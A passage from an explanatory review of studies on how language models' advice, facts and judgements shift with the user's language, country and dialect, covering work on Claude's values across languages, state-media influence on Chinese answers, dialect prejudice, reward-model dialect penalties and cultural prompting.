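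The AI judges also knew each user's country, which could have influenced their scores. The audit accidentally tested this by using English as the local language for Nigeria, which made the Nigerian version without a country identical to the American one. The judges gave the answers 4.17 and 4.23, so the country made little difference to the scores in this case.

### Naming a country and changing the language

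To isolate the effect of language, Jeripity Venkata compared the two versions that named the user's country. Claude's advice scored 0.14 points lower in the local language than in English, meaning it was slightly more collectivist. Gemini's scored 0.14 points higher. GPT-5.4's scored 0.09 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

Jeripity Venkata infers that the user's language makes Claude defer more to local culture and Gemini defer less, and that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country. The differences are too small to support three distinct mechanisms. After a standard correction for running three tests, Claude's result would be borderline and Gemini's would no longer be significant. The prompts also came from Google Translate, so awkward Hindi phrasing could have influenced the advice.

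Naming the country usually had a larger effect. In Japanese, the average score fell from 3.90 to 3.63 when the user added "I am from Japan". Almost everyone who writes in Japanese is from Japan, so the sentence added little information. It may have signaled that culture mattered to the answer, much as a single local word did in the experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues. But naming the country didn't always make the advice more collectivist, since the scores rose slightly in Portuguese and German.

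These results seem to conflict with Pourdavood's finding that Claude Sonnet 4 gave substantially the same advice whichever country the user named, though less so for Claude than for the other models. When Jeripity Venkata compared English prompts that named a country with the American version, the confidence interval for Claude's change included zero, while those for GPT-5.4 and Gemini did not. Claude may adjust its advice only slightly to the user's country, but ten dilemmas are too few to tell.

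### American facts in other languages

Factual questions avoid much of this trouble because each one has a right answer in each country. Mor-Lan and colleagues created LocQA, the test in which half of the responses in languages other than English contained American answers, about twice the rate expected by coincidence. Bilingual annotators translated its questions into 12 languages and supplied 2,156 answers for 49 combinations of language and place. They avoided words that would reveal the country. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", which refers only to Israel's.

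The measure of American bias is the rate at which a model mentions the American answer, minus the expected rate. For example, if four countries share a language and one has the same voting age as the United States, the expected rate is 25 per cent, so a model that mentions the American age every time scores 0.75. The 32 models averaged 0.24, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

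The bias varied greatly by subject. On questions about government, infrastructure and other national facts, responses included the American answer 41 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 10 per cent. On questions about law, they included it 59 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 54 per cent.

Among countries that share a language, models also favoured some over others. In Spanish, they too often gave answers that were correct for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and too rarely gave answers that were correct for Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua. Countries with more speakers generally scored higher, but a tenfold increase in population raised a country's score by only about 0.19, where 1 is a fair share. The English version covers only places with at least a million native speakers, so it leaves out India and Nigeria.

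Tuning increased the American bias in every model family, but it usually made models treat countries that share a language more evenly. Mor-Lan and colleagues think both changes occurred because tuned models give longer lists of answers. The families whose lists grew most also had the largest increases in American bias, with a correlation of 0.95.

The measure counts an American answer the same whether it appears alone or in a long list, though an American answer in a long list does less harm. But longer lists do not explain why the extra country is so often the United States, which the test counts as relevant only for English and Spanish.

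When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the place in the question, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers. That share can rise even when the number of American answers falls. If one model makes 30 mistakes, 6 of them American, and a more accurate model makes 10, 4 of them American, the American share doubles from 20 to 40 per cent.

### Claude's tone in 20 languages

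Researchers wrote the questions for both tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude subjective tasks, such as advising on a new job. The sample was divided equally among the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai and three models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The researchers combined 3,307 values they had identified in earlier conversations into 339 by grouping those with similar meanings. Claude then read each conversation and marked which of these values appeared in the replies. The researchers used dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique, to find which values tended to appear together and arrange them along four axes. For instance, replies that expressed encouragement also tended to express positivity and were less likely to express accuracy, so encouragement and positivity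 are on the warmth side of one axis and accuracy is on the rigour side.

The table shows the languages in which Claude leaned furthest toward each end.

| Axis | First end | Second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth to rigour | Hindi and Arabic | English and Russian |
| Depth to brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour to execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Candour here means being open about uncertainty and mistakes, and execution means producing a polished, confident result. Claude's responses varied most between languages in warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and praised users' ideas more. In English and Russian, it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence more often. Anthropic notes that two people with the same business plan, one writing in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different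 impressions of its quality.

Hindi speakers might ask for emotional support more often, or write more warmly themselves. The researchers therefore controlled for each conversation's task and topic, and for the values the user expressed. These controls make such explanations less likely, but they would miss differences that the categories don't capture, such as a difference in age or profession between people who use Claude in Hindi and those who use it in Russian.

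The four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values, much more than the 1 per cent or so they would capture if the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally. But they miss the other 85 per cent, so two languages could match on all four axes and still differ in how Claude talks about religion or family.

A more serious problem for the comparison between languages is that Claude labelled the replies. Hindi has polite forms of address that English lacks, and Claude may label a reply as warm because of them even when a Hindi speaker would find it merely polite. Anthropic could test this by translating replies into several languages and checking whether the labels change. Native speakers could also label a sample.

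Even if the labels are right, they mostly describe Claude's manner. Deference on this scale means accommodating the user, while Jeripity Venkata was measuring something closer to deference to the user's family. The two can conflict. For example, if a woman writing in Arabic wants to keep her job but her husband objects, a Claude that defers more to the user might support her more readily.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them users would want. Claude's training may have instilled the intended values less thoroughly in languages with less data. Claude may also be matching real differences in how people talk, and if so, making it equally blunt in every language would be a mistake.

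### English and Chinese prompts

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT psychological tests in English and Chinese, then repeated them with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both models gave more weight to the group and to context in Chinese, and more weight to the individual and to formal logic in English.

MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes tasks in which models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", chose between pairs of overlapping circles to show how close a person is to relatives or colleagues, and judged whether someone's behaviour came from personality or the situation. In a more practical test, GPT advised an insurance company on which of two slogans to use. It leaned toward "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and the one about "your family's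 future" in Chinese.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, doubt that this effect is general. If it were, a model would partly adapt to its users without being told anything about them. They object that the original study used only two models and 4 to 12 items per task, and that its items were not released. They wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four similar experiments and tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5. They found no overall effect of language in any of the four.

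Sun and Wang's results suggest a weak, irregular effect more than no effect. They tested eight models in four experiments and report significant results in seven of the 32 comparisons, when one or two would be expected by chance. GPT-4.1 was sensitive to language in two experiments, while Claude, Gemini and Grok were not sensitive to it in any.

The replication also differed from the original in ways that could have hidden an effect. Sun and Wang asked the models to justify each answer, which Khan and colleagues had found can change a model's preferences. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, Sun and Wang also told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. A model that follows this instruction should answer like a Chinese person even in English, so switching languages would change little.

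Someone could settle much of this by running the original items on the eight newer models, with and without the request for reasons. Until then, the original study is good evidence about two models on a few tasks, but not good evidence that chatbots in general think differently in Chinese.

### Language skill and cultural fit

A model might adapt poorly to a culture because it doesn't know the language well enough. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They asked each model, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, to imagine surveying random people about a topic and to write the replies. They then compared the share of imagined people in favour with the share in real surveys from countries where people speak the language.

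In all four languages, the Gemma models that were better at the language imagined opinions closer to real ones. With OpenAI's models, this pattern was clear only in English, and in Dutch the better models were further from real opinion. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill helps up to a point, after which other parts of training matter more. That would fit the results, since the Gemma models were smaller and had more to gain.

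Each family has only three models, so one unusual model can determine the trend. A model's consistency predicted how closely it matched real opinion better than its language skill did. Models that gave similar results each time they imagined a survey on the same topic tended to match more closely, but even the best correlations with real opinion were only about 0.4.

The researchers also checked whether the imagined people resembled Americans more than local people. This was true for five of the six models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. English-heavy training and the English-leaning processing found inside some models therefore don't always produce an American lean. However, the method tests a model's estimates of other people's opinions, not the advice it gives.

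Models can also perform well across languages but have weak knowledge of local facts and culture. *MSQA* (2026) found this pattern when it tested 21 models on 1,064 questions drawn from native sources in 11 language groups. The models often answered confidently about unfamiliar cultures, so a user could not tell from the tone when an answer was unreliable. A model that got a question right once might also get it wrong when asked again.

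### Answers about China in Chinese

Even when a model's answers change with the language of the question, they may not represent the people who speak that language. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked commercial models about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants then compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, which had been translated into the same language and left unlabelled. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance.

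When an AI judge replaced the assistants, the figure was 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus, so the difference persisted in larger models. The difference also appeared with questions from real users. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer ones and found that answers in Chinese were still more favourable.

They trace much of this to state media in the training text. In CulturaX, a public training set derived mainly from Common Crawl, 3.1 million Chinese documents shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known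 government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in the training set.

An experiment supports the causal claim. Researchers gave Llama 2 extra training on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or random web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

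The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, but they also made answers in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, more favourable to Beijing. A Taiwanese user who writes in her own language could therefore get an answer further from her views than if she had asked in English.

Favourable answers may match what many people in China would say. In Jeripity Venkata's survey figures, read according to the actual questionnaire, Chinese respondents report more confidence in their government than those in the other nine countries. A test that compared models with survey averages might therefore score the favourable answers as a better cultural fit. But people may not criticise an authoritarian government freely to an interviewer, and the state media that influence the models also influence the public.

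Waight and colleagues also examined 37 countries besides China, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers about its government tended to be in the local language compared with English. This correlation may have other causes, because countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. The comparison also cannot show which answer is more accurate, because English text about foreign governments has its own slants.

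A developer could remove the difference by having the model translate every question into English before answering it. Chinese users would then get the slant of the English text instead, and an audit comparing the two languages would find nothing wrong.

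## How models treat speakers of dialects

Models may also treat speakers of the same language differently depending on their dialect. A model may misunderstand them, or understand them but reply in the standard variety that schools teach and newspapers use. It may also judge them, for example by rating a job applicant as less intelligent because of her grammar. These harms can occur separately. A model could understand a Nigerian applicant perfectly and answer her politely in American English, then rank her below other candidates when an employer asks it to compare them.

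### The matched guise method

Linguists measure prejudice against dialects with the matched guise technique. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers on traits such as intelligence. If the content is the same, a difference in the ratings should come from the way of speaking.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this technique for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a study that *Nature* published later that year. They used tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. One tweet reads "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream cus they ...", where "be" marks something that happens regularly. The standard version reads "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream because they ...".

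The researchers put each version into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model considered various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The score for an adjective x is

q(x) = average over all pairs of log [ p(x after the dialect version) / p(x after the standard version) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6 per cent after the dialect version of the dream tweet and 0.4 per cent after the standard version (the numbers are invented). The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm, about 0.41, is the pair's score. If "lazy" is equally likely after both versions of a second tweet, that pair scores 0, and the average is about 0.2. A positive score means the model links the word more with the dialect. If the probability of "intelligent" is 0.2 per cent after the dialect version of the dream tweet and 0.4 per cent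 after the standard one, that pair scores −0.69. Each score compares a word's probability only with that of the same word after the other version, so it doesn't matter that some adjectives are more common than others.

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 matched pairs. They also compared 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety, because people who write in different dialects may write about different subjects. The two comparisons gave similar results.

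### Open and covert prejudice

The tests covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose words from a list to describe ethnic groups. The table shows the five adjectives that three OpenAI models linked most strongly with Black people, first when the prompt named the group and then when it only quoted text in the dialect.

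| Model | Prompt named Black people | Prompt quoted African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (no human feedback) | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 (human feedback) | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 (human feedback) | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

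On a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), open stereotypes became more favourable, from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. Covert stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English, but their covert stereotypes were stronger.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. The result could also be explained by the training prompts, which probably included many about race and few or none that invited a judgement of someone's dialect. Training would then have changed only the answers about race. Ryan and colleagues found something similar when the Starling reward model's strong preferences about countries did not carry over to the chat model trained with it.

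They also report that the covert stereotypes were more negative than any researchers have recorded in people. That comparison is a bit unfair, because the people in the older studies described a named group and never saw the tweets. They might have been just as harsh if they had.

The prejudice also affected decisions. The models linked African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard and singer, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. They tended to link less prestigious jobs more strongly with the dialect, although this pattern was not statistically significant in GPT-3.5.

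In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. In prompts where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over a life sentence for 27.7 per cent of African American English users and 22.8 per cent of standard English users. No court would hold such a trial, so these rates do not predict real sentences. But a tweet about bad dreams is not evidence of guilt in either dialect, so the rates should have been equal.

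### Newer models and African American English

Models still showed this prejudice in early 2026. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both standard and African American English. The gap in the table is the share of "yes" answers for the dialect version minus the share for the standard version.

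| Question | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −0.31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −0.18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +0.15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +0.09 | 18 of 19 |

If a model rated 90 per cent of the standard texts as professional, a gap of −0.77 would mean it rated 13 per cent of the dialect texts as professional.

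I would put less weight on the first row than the size of its gap suggests. Many speakers of African American English avoid it at work, so a model that labels it unprofessional may reflect a convention, however unjust. The gaps in hiring and intelligence are harder to excuse. Even those may be exaggerated, because Törnberg added dialect features systematically from a list, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that a higher density of dialect features produced stronger stereotypes. Some of the features, such as "ain't" and dropping the "g" in "-ing", are also informal, so part of the gap may be a penalty for informality.

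Names had the opposite effect in a second experiment, in which Törnberg changed only the name in short biographies. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white ones. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors look for most often. An employer who checked a hiring model by swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha" would find no discrimination against Black applicants, even if the model rated them lower for their grammar.

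Such a model would often have to compare applicants, which seems to increase the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. Articulation and sophistication were among the traits with the largest gaps. Most gaps grew when the models saw both versions together instead of separately. DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half on average, relative to how much they varied from pair to pair. In a side-by-side comparison, the model has only the dialect to judge. Real applications differ in many other ways, so the effect on a shortlist could be smaller.

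Letting a model reason before it answers might help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning cut a GPT model's implicit bias score from 0.41 to 0.13 and reduced Claude's by a similar amount or more, but did not significantly change Gemini's or Llama's. Reasoning also had no effect on stereotypes about skin tone, so its effect on dialect bias will remain uncertain until someone runs the matched guise test with reasoning switched on and off.

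### German dialects

African American English is so closely tied to race in the United States that findings about it might not apply to other dialects. More than 40 per cent of Germans speak a regional dialect, and stereotypes about these speakers are mainly about the countryside. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations that a native speaker had corrected. They tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini.

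Each model saw both texts as the work of "Writer A" and "Writer B" and assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. Half the adjectives fitted a stereotype of dialect speakers, such as "uneducated" or "illiterate", and half meant the opposite. The bias score is

bias = (stereotypical share of the dialect writer's adjectives) + (opposite share of the standard writer's adjectives) − 1

If the dialect writer gets four words for "uneducated" and one for "educated", and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1, or 0.6. The score is about 0 when words are assigned at random and 1 when every word follows the stereotype.

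GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 on education. It also had to match two writers with two jobs, for example by sending one to a job stall for psychiatrists and the other to a stall for farmworkers. It scored 0.91 on a comparable scale, which means it gave the dialect writer the job needing less education about 95 per cent of the time. Within each model family, the larger model was usually more biased, as in the American study.

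These scores exaggerate how strongly a model holds the stereotype, because it had to call one of the two writers uneducated, and even a slight preference produces a score of 1 if it is consistent. Also, not every association is a prejudice. Dialect speakers live in rural areas more often than other Germans, so a model that guesses "rural" may just be reflecting that difference.

Bui and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar spelling alone explained the models' bias. They garbled about half of the words in the standard texts, and the models were still more biased against the dialects than against the garbled texts on every trait except friendliness. Friendliness is the one positive trait in the stereotype. Germans tend to find dialect speakers friendlier, but in the adjective task the models more often called them unfriendly.

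Telling the models that a writer used a dialect, without showing any text, usually increased the bias. Kondapally and colleagues also often found larger gaps when they labelled the tweets and showed them side by side. Both teams say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found open prejudice much milder than covert prejudice. But Hofmann and colleagues had named a race rather than a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting Black people, but they probably haven't tried to stop them from insulting speakers of Alemannic.

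### Dutch street language

Young people in multi-ethnic Dutch cities use *Straattaal* ("street language"), which mixes Dutch with words from languages such as Moroccan Arabic and Sranan, a language of Suriname. *Doekoe*, for example, means money. For *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues gave 83 Dutch speakers a reaction-time test and a rating task, and gave models versions of both.

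People and models both linked Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds, and the link was stronger in larger and newer models. The link alone is not prejudice, since Straattaal did develop among migrant communities and a model with more information about the Netherlands should reflect that. But it shows that a model can infer a user's likely background from a few words, which is the first step in any prejudice against the speaker.

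### Understanding Arabic dialects

Arabic speakers grow up speaking a dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic at school. Dialects vary within countries as well as between them. In *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), Altakrori, Habash and colleagues gave 19 open models exam questions in different dialects and found that results varied substantially between them.

*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compares two Egyptian dialects. Cairene has the most prestige. Sa'idi has the second most speakers, and other Egyptians stereotype them as rural and uneducated. The researchers took Sa'idi sentences, usually changed one feature to its Cairene equivalent, and checked which version a model found more probable. Three Arabic-focused models and one with extra training on Egyptian Arabic chose the Cairene version around 80 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose it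 about half the time. The models almost never chose nonsense versions, so they did recognise Sa'idi as Arabic.

A lower probability may only reflect how rarely people write Sa'idi online. Whether the model still answers questions correctly matters more to a Sa'idi speaker. When Eida and colleagues tested three of the models on exam questions with a single feature changed, accuracy was 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower in Sa'idi than in Cairene in eight of nine comparisons. With two or more features changed, the loss ranged from 0.8 to 3.9 points.

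When NileChat, the model with extra Egyptian training, answered a question correctly in Cairene, it got the same question wrong in Sa'idi about 35 per cent of the time. When it answered correctly in Sa'idi, it got the question wrong in Cairene about 32 per cent of the time. Most of the loss therefore comes from the small model's inconsistent answers, and the dialect itself accounts for a few points. All the models tested have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may do better.

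*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave lower-quality answers to questions in less prestigious English dialects. Typing errors widened the difference.

### Replies in the standard variety

A model that understands a dialect may still not write in it. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. The messages were mostly letters, social media posts and texts about everyday life. For each variety, they chose ten distinctive features and counted how often these appeared in the messages and in the model's replies.

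Replies to messages in standard American English had 78 per cent as many of the features as the messages themselves, compared with 3 per cent for African American English. The table shows the figures for the other eight varieties and the share of texts with recognisably British spelling.

| Variety | Features kept (%) | British spelling in messages (%) | British spelling in replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
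| Standard British | 72 | 45 | 5 |
| Indian | 16 | 59 | 9 |
| Nigerian | 13 | 22 | 1 |
| Kenyan | 10 | 34 | 4 |
| Irish | 4 | 58 | 2 |
| Scottish | 3 | 67 | 4 |
| Singaporean | 3 | 28 | 6 |
| Jamaican | 2 | 13 | 0 |

The replies mostly kept a dialect's vocabulary but dropped its grammar. When a Kenyan message mentioned *nyama choma* (roast meat), the reply repeated the phrase. But 19 Kenyan messages left out articles, as in "All I wish you is happy stay", and only one reply did. The high figure for British English is misleading because most of the British features that survived are also normal in American English. Spelling is a better measure of how British users fared, and the spelling results are consistent with the assistant's default to American English.

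For some users, a standard reply is normal. Teachers in Nairobi also correct missing articles, and Arabic speakers are used to reading Modern Standard Arabic. Models often answer dialectal Arabic in the standard variety. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) examined models' internal vectors for 25 dialects and found no dominant variety, which suggests that models don't convert dialects into the standard internally, the way some researchers think they convert other languages into English. The tendency to answer in the standard variety probably arises later, when the model selects output words. Possible reasons include the large share of standard text in training, the lack of fixed spelling in the dialects, and preference training.

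### How native speakers rated the replies

Fleisig and colleagues also asked native speakers of each variety to rate replies on five-point scales. Compared with GPT-3.5's replies to standard American and British messages, its ordinary replies to the other eight varieties were rated 25 per cent more demeaning, 19 per cent more stereotyping, 15 per cent more condescending and 9 per cent worse at understanding the message. They were also rated about 10 per cent more respectful, perhaps because standard English sounds polite. Among the eight, only replies to African American English did not seem more stereotyping.

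The raters came from an online platform that did not recruit in countries such as Nigeria or Singapore, so many lived abroad. They may have been more alert to stereotypes, or more used to standard English, than people living in those countries.

The comparison with GPT-4 covers only replies in which the researchers told the model to match the user's style. The same instruction had made GPT-3.5's replies more stereotyping and worse at understanding. GPT-4 did 10 per cent better than GPT-3.5 on understanding and 6 per cent better on both warmth and friendliness, but its replies were 18 per cent more stereotyping. That increase was larger for the standard varieties (39 per cent) than for the other eight (14 per cent). The study does not show whether GPT-4's replies without that instruction were better than GPT-3.5's.

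### Dialect penalties in reward models

Reward models could make some of these harms worse, since developers use their scores to train assistants. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used a program to convert the prompts and answers into African American English and tested the models again. On average, the models chose the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the dialect, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17.

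In one case, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the question used standard wording, a reward model scored a refusal higher than the answer "1234". When the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored "1234" higher. Training on such scores would make an assistant less careful with people who write in the dialect.

All 17 reward models also gave the converted answers lower scores than the standard originals. Even when the prompt was in African American English, they tended to favour replies in standard English. Such scoring could quickly push a model away from the dialect. Suppose a model writes 40 per cent of its replies to dialect users in their dialect, and a reward model scores those replies 0.3 points lower than equally good standard ones. With β at 0.1, the formula for preference training multiplies the odds of a dialect reply by exp(−0.3/0.1), or about 0.05, and the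 share falls to 3 per cent. If developers then use that model's replies as example conversations for its successor, the successor starts with even less of the dialect than the filtered pretraining text alone would have left it.

The evidence for this penalty is weaker than the evidence for the loss of accuracy. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, only six reward models scored standard English significantly higher, while nine scored African American English significantly higher. Speakers of the dialect had rated text from one of the conversion tools as only moderately natural, so the reward models may have been penalising clumsy writing. However, the human-written texts were scored without prompts, and reward models are meant to score answers to prompts. It is therefore unclear from either test whether a fluent, helpful answer would score lower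 for being in the dialect.

The penalty may also rarely apply, because a model that has seen little of the dialect is unlikely to reply in it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the dialect at between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets. This scarcity may explain the standard replies as well as any penalty does.

### Whether users want a model to imitate their dialect

If developers removed every penalty and the assistant began to answer in the user's dialect, many users might dislike it. A person who adopts the speech of a minority they don't belong to can seem to be mocking or appropriating it, and a company's chatbot has even less claim to that speech. In the study by Fleisig and colleagues, one Singaporean found a reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy", and a speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing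 it.

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) studied how 498 speakers of African American English responded to an assistant that used either their dialect or standard English. The participants watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch, while the assistant suggested answers. They preferred the standard English assistant, trusted it more and accepted its suggestions more often, although the researchers had expected them to trust and rely more on the one that used their dialect. A second group, 487 speakers of queer slang, also relied more on the standard English assistant, but they had no clear preference between the two and felt more socially connected to the one that used their slang.

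People want reliable answers when they take a quiz about a video, and school and work may have taught them to associate reliability with standard English. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans and found that their preferences depended on the situation. Most wanted either standard English or the option to switch. They leaned toward standard English for email and were more open to automatic dialect matching in text messages.

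Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The raters found the models' African American English as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and neither mocking nor offensive. This result seems to conflict with the complaints about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the task was easier. The models continued a real speaker's words after seeing two to five authentic examples, whereas GPT-4 had to infer a style from one message and reply as a chatbot. People may also accept a dialect in a passage about someone else's life but dislike it when a chatbot uses it with them.

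This favours letting users choose which variety of English a model replies in, rather than having it imitate them automatically, at least for African American English. That is the only dialect here for which researchers have asked more than a few speakers what they prefer. The setting would not address the other harms, because a model that replies in the variety a user chose can still misread her message or tell an employer that she sounds uneducated.

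## How far prompting can shift the defaults

A dialect setting would let users choose one thing that a model otherwise assumes, and they can already specify many others in the prompt. The table sorts the usual prompting methods by what the user supplies. The prompts about Egypt and Jordan use the wording of two experiments, and the other prompts are illustrations.

| What the user supplies | Sample prompt |
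|---|---|
| A location | "I'm writing to you from Egypt." |
| A person to answer as | "You are an average human being born in Jordan and living in Jordan." |
| Another language | "Bagaimana sebaiknya saya menghadapi pertengkaran keluarga?" (Indonesian for "How should I deal with a family quarrel?") |
| A detailed persona or sample text | "God is very important in your life. You have never signed a petition, and you are very proud of your country." |
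| A system prompt on style | "Write in British English. Be brief and formal, and avoid the language of therapy." |

Changing only the language is the least reliable of these methods. When *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* compared Chinese and English prompts, the models' interpretations of a scene differed in the opposite direction from people's. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) questioned a model called JEV in English and Arabic. In 15 of 16 combinations of language and set-up, the answers it gave without a persona were closer to its answers as an American than to its answers as a Saudi. Tao and colleagues also object on practical grounds that many people have to write in English at work but would rather convey their own values than American ones.

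### Answering as someone from a country

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country. To test it, Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models the cultural map's ten questions, once for each of 107 countries and territories. They then measured how far the answers fell from each country's real position on the map. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* repeated the experiment in 2026 on five open models, with a shorter instruction that began "You are a citizen of". The table shows average distances in map units.

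| Model | No country named | Country named | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

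Naming the country in the prompt moved every model's answers closer, on average, to that country's real ones. The distance fell by more than a third for GPT-4 and its two successors, but by only 12 per cent for GPT-3 and 16 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the three newer models, answers moved closer for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. GPT-4o's remaining distance, 1.57 units, is about the same as the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

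Prompting made the match worse for some countries, which the averages do not show. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Its default answers had almost matched Finland's, so telling it to be Finnish must have shifted them by at least 2.2 units. Much the same happened with Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra, and the distance from Taiwan grew from 2.40 to 3.94. The model may have exaggerated whatever it associates with each nationality, but the distances alone do not show this.

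A program produced the optimised prompts in the last column. A language model proposes wordings, and the program tries them on 80 per cent of the countries, keeps the one with the shortest average distance and checks it on the rest. The optimised prompts did better than the handwritten instruction for four of the five models. But the final check used new countries with the same ten questions, so the prompts might not help with other questions.

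### Jobs and value personas

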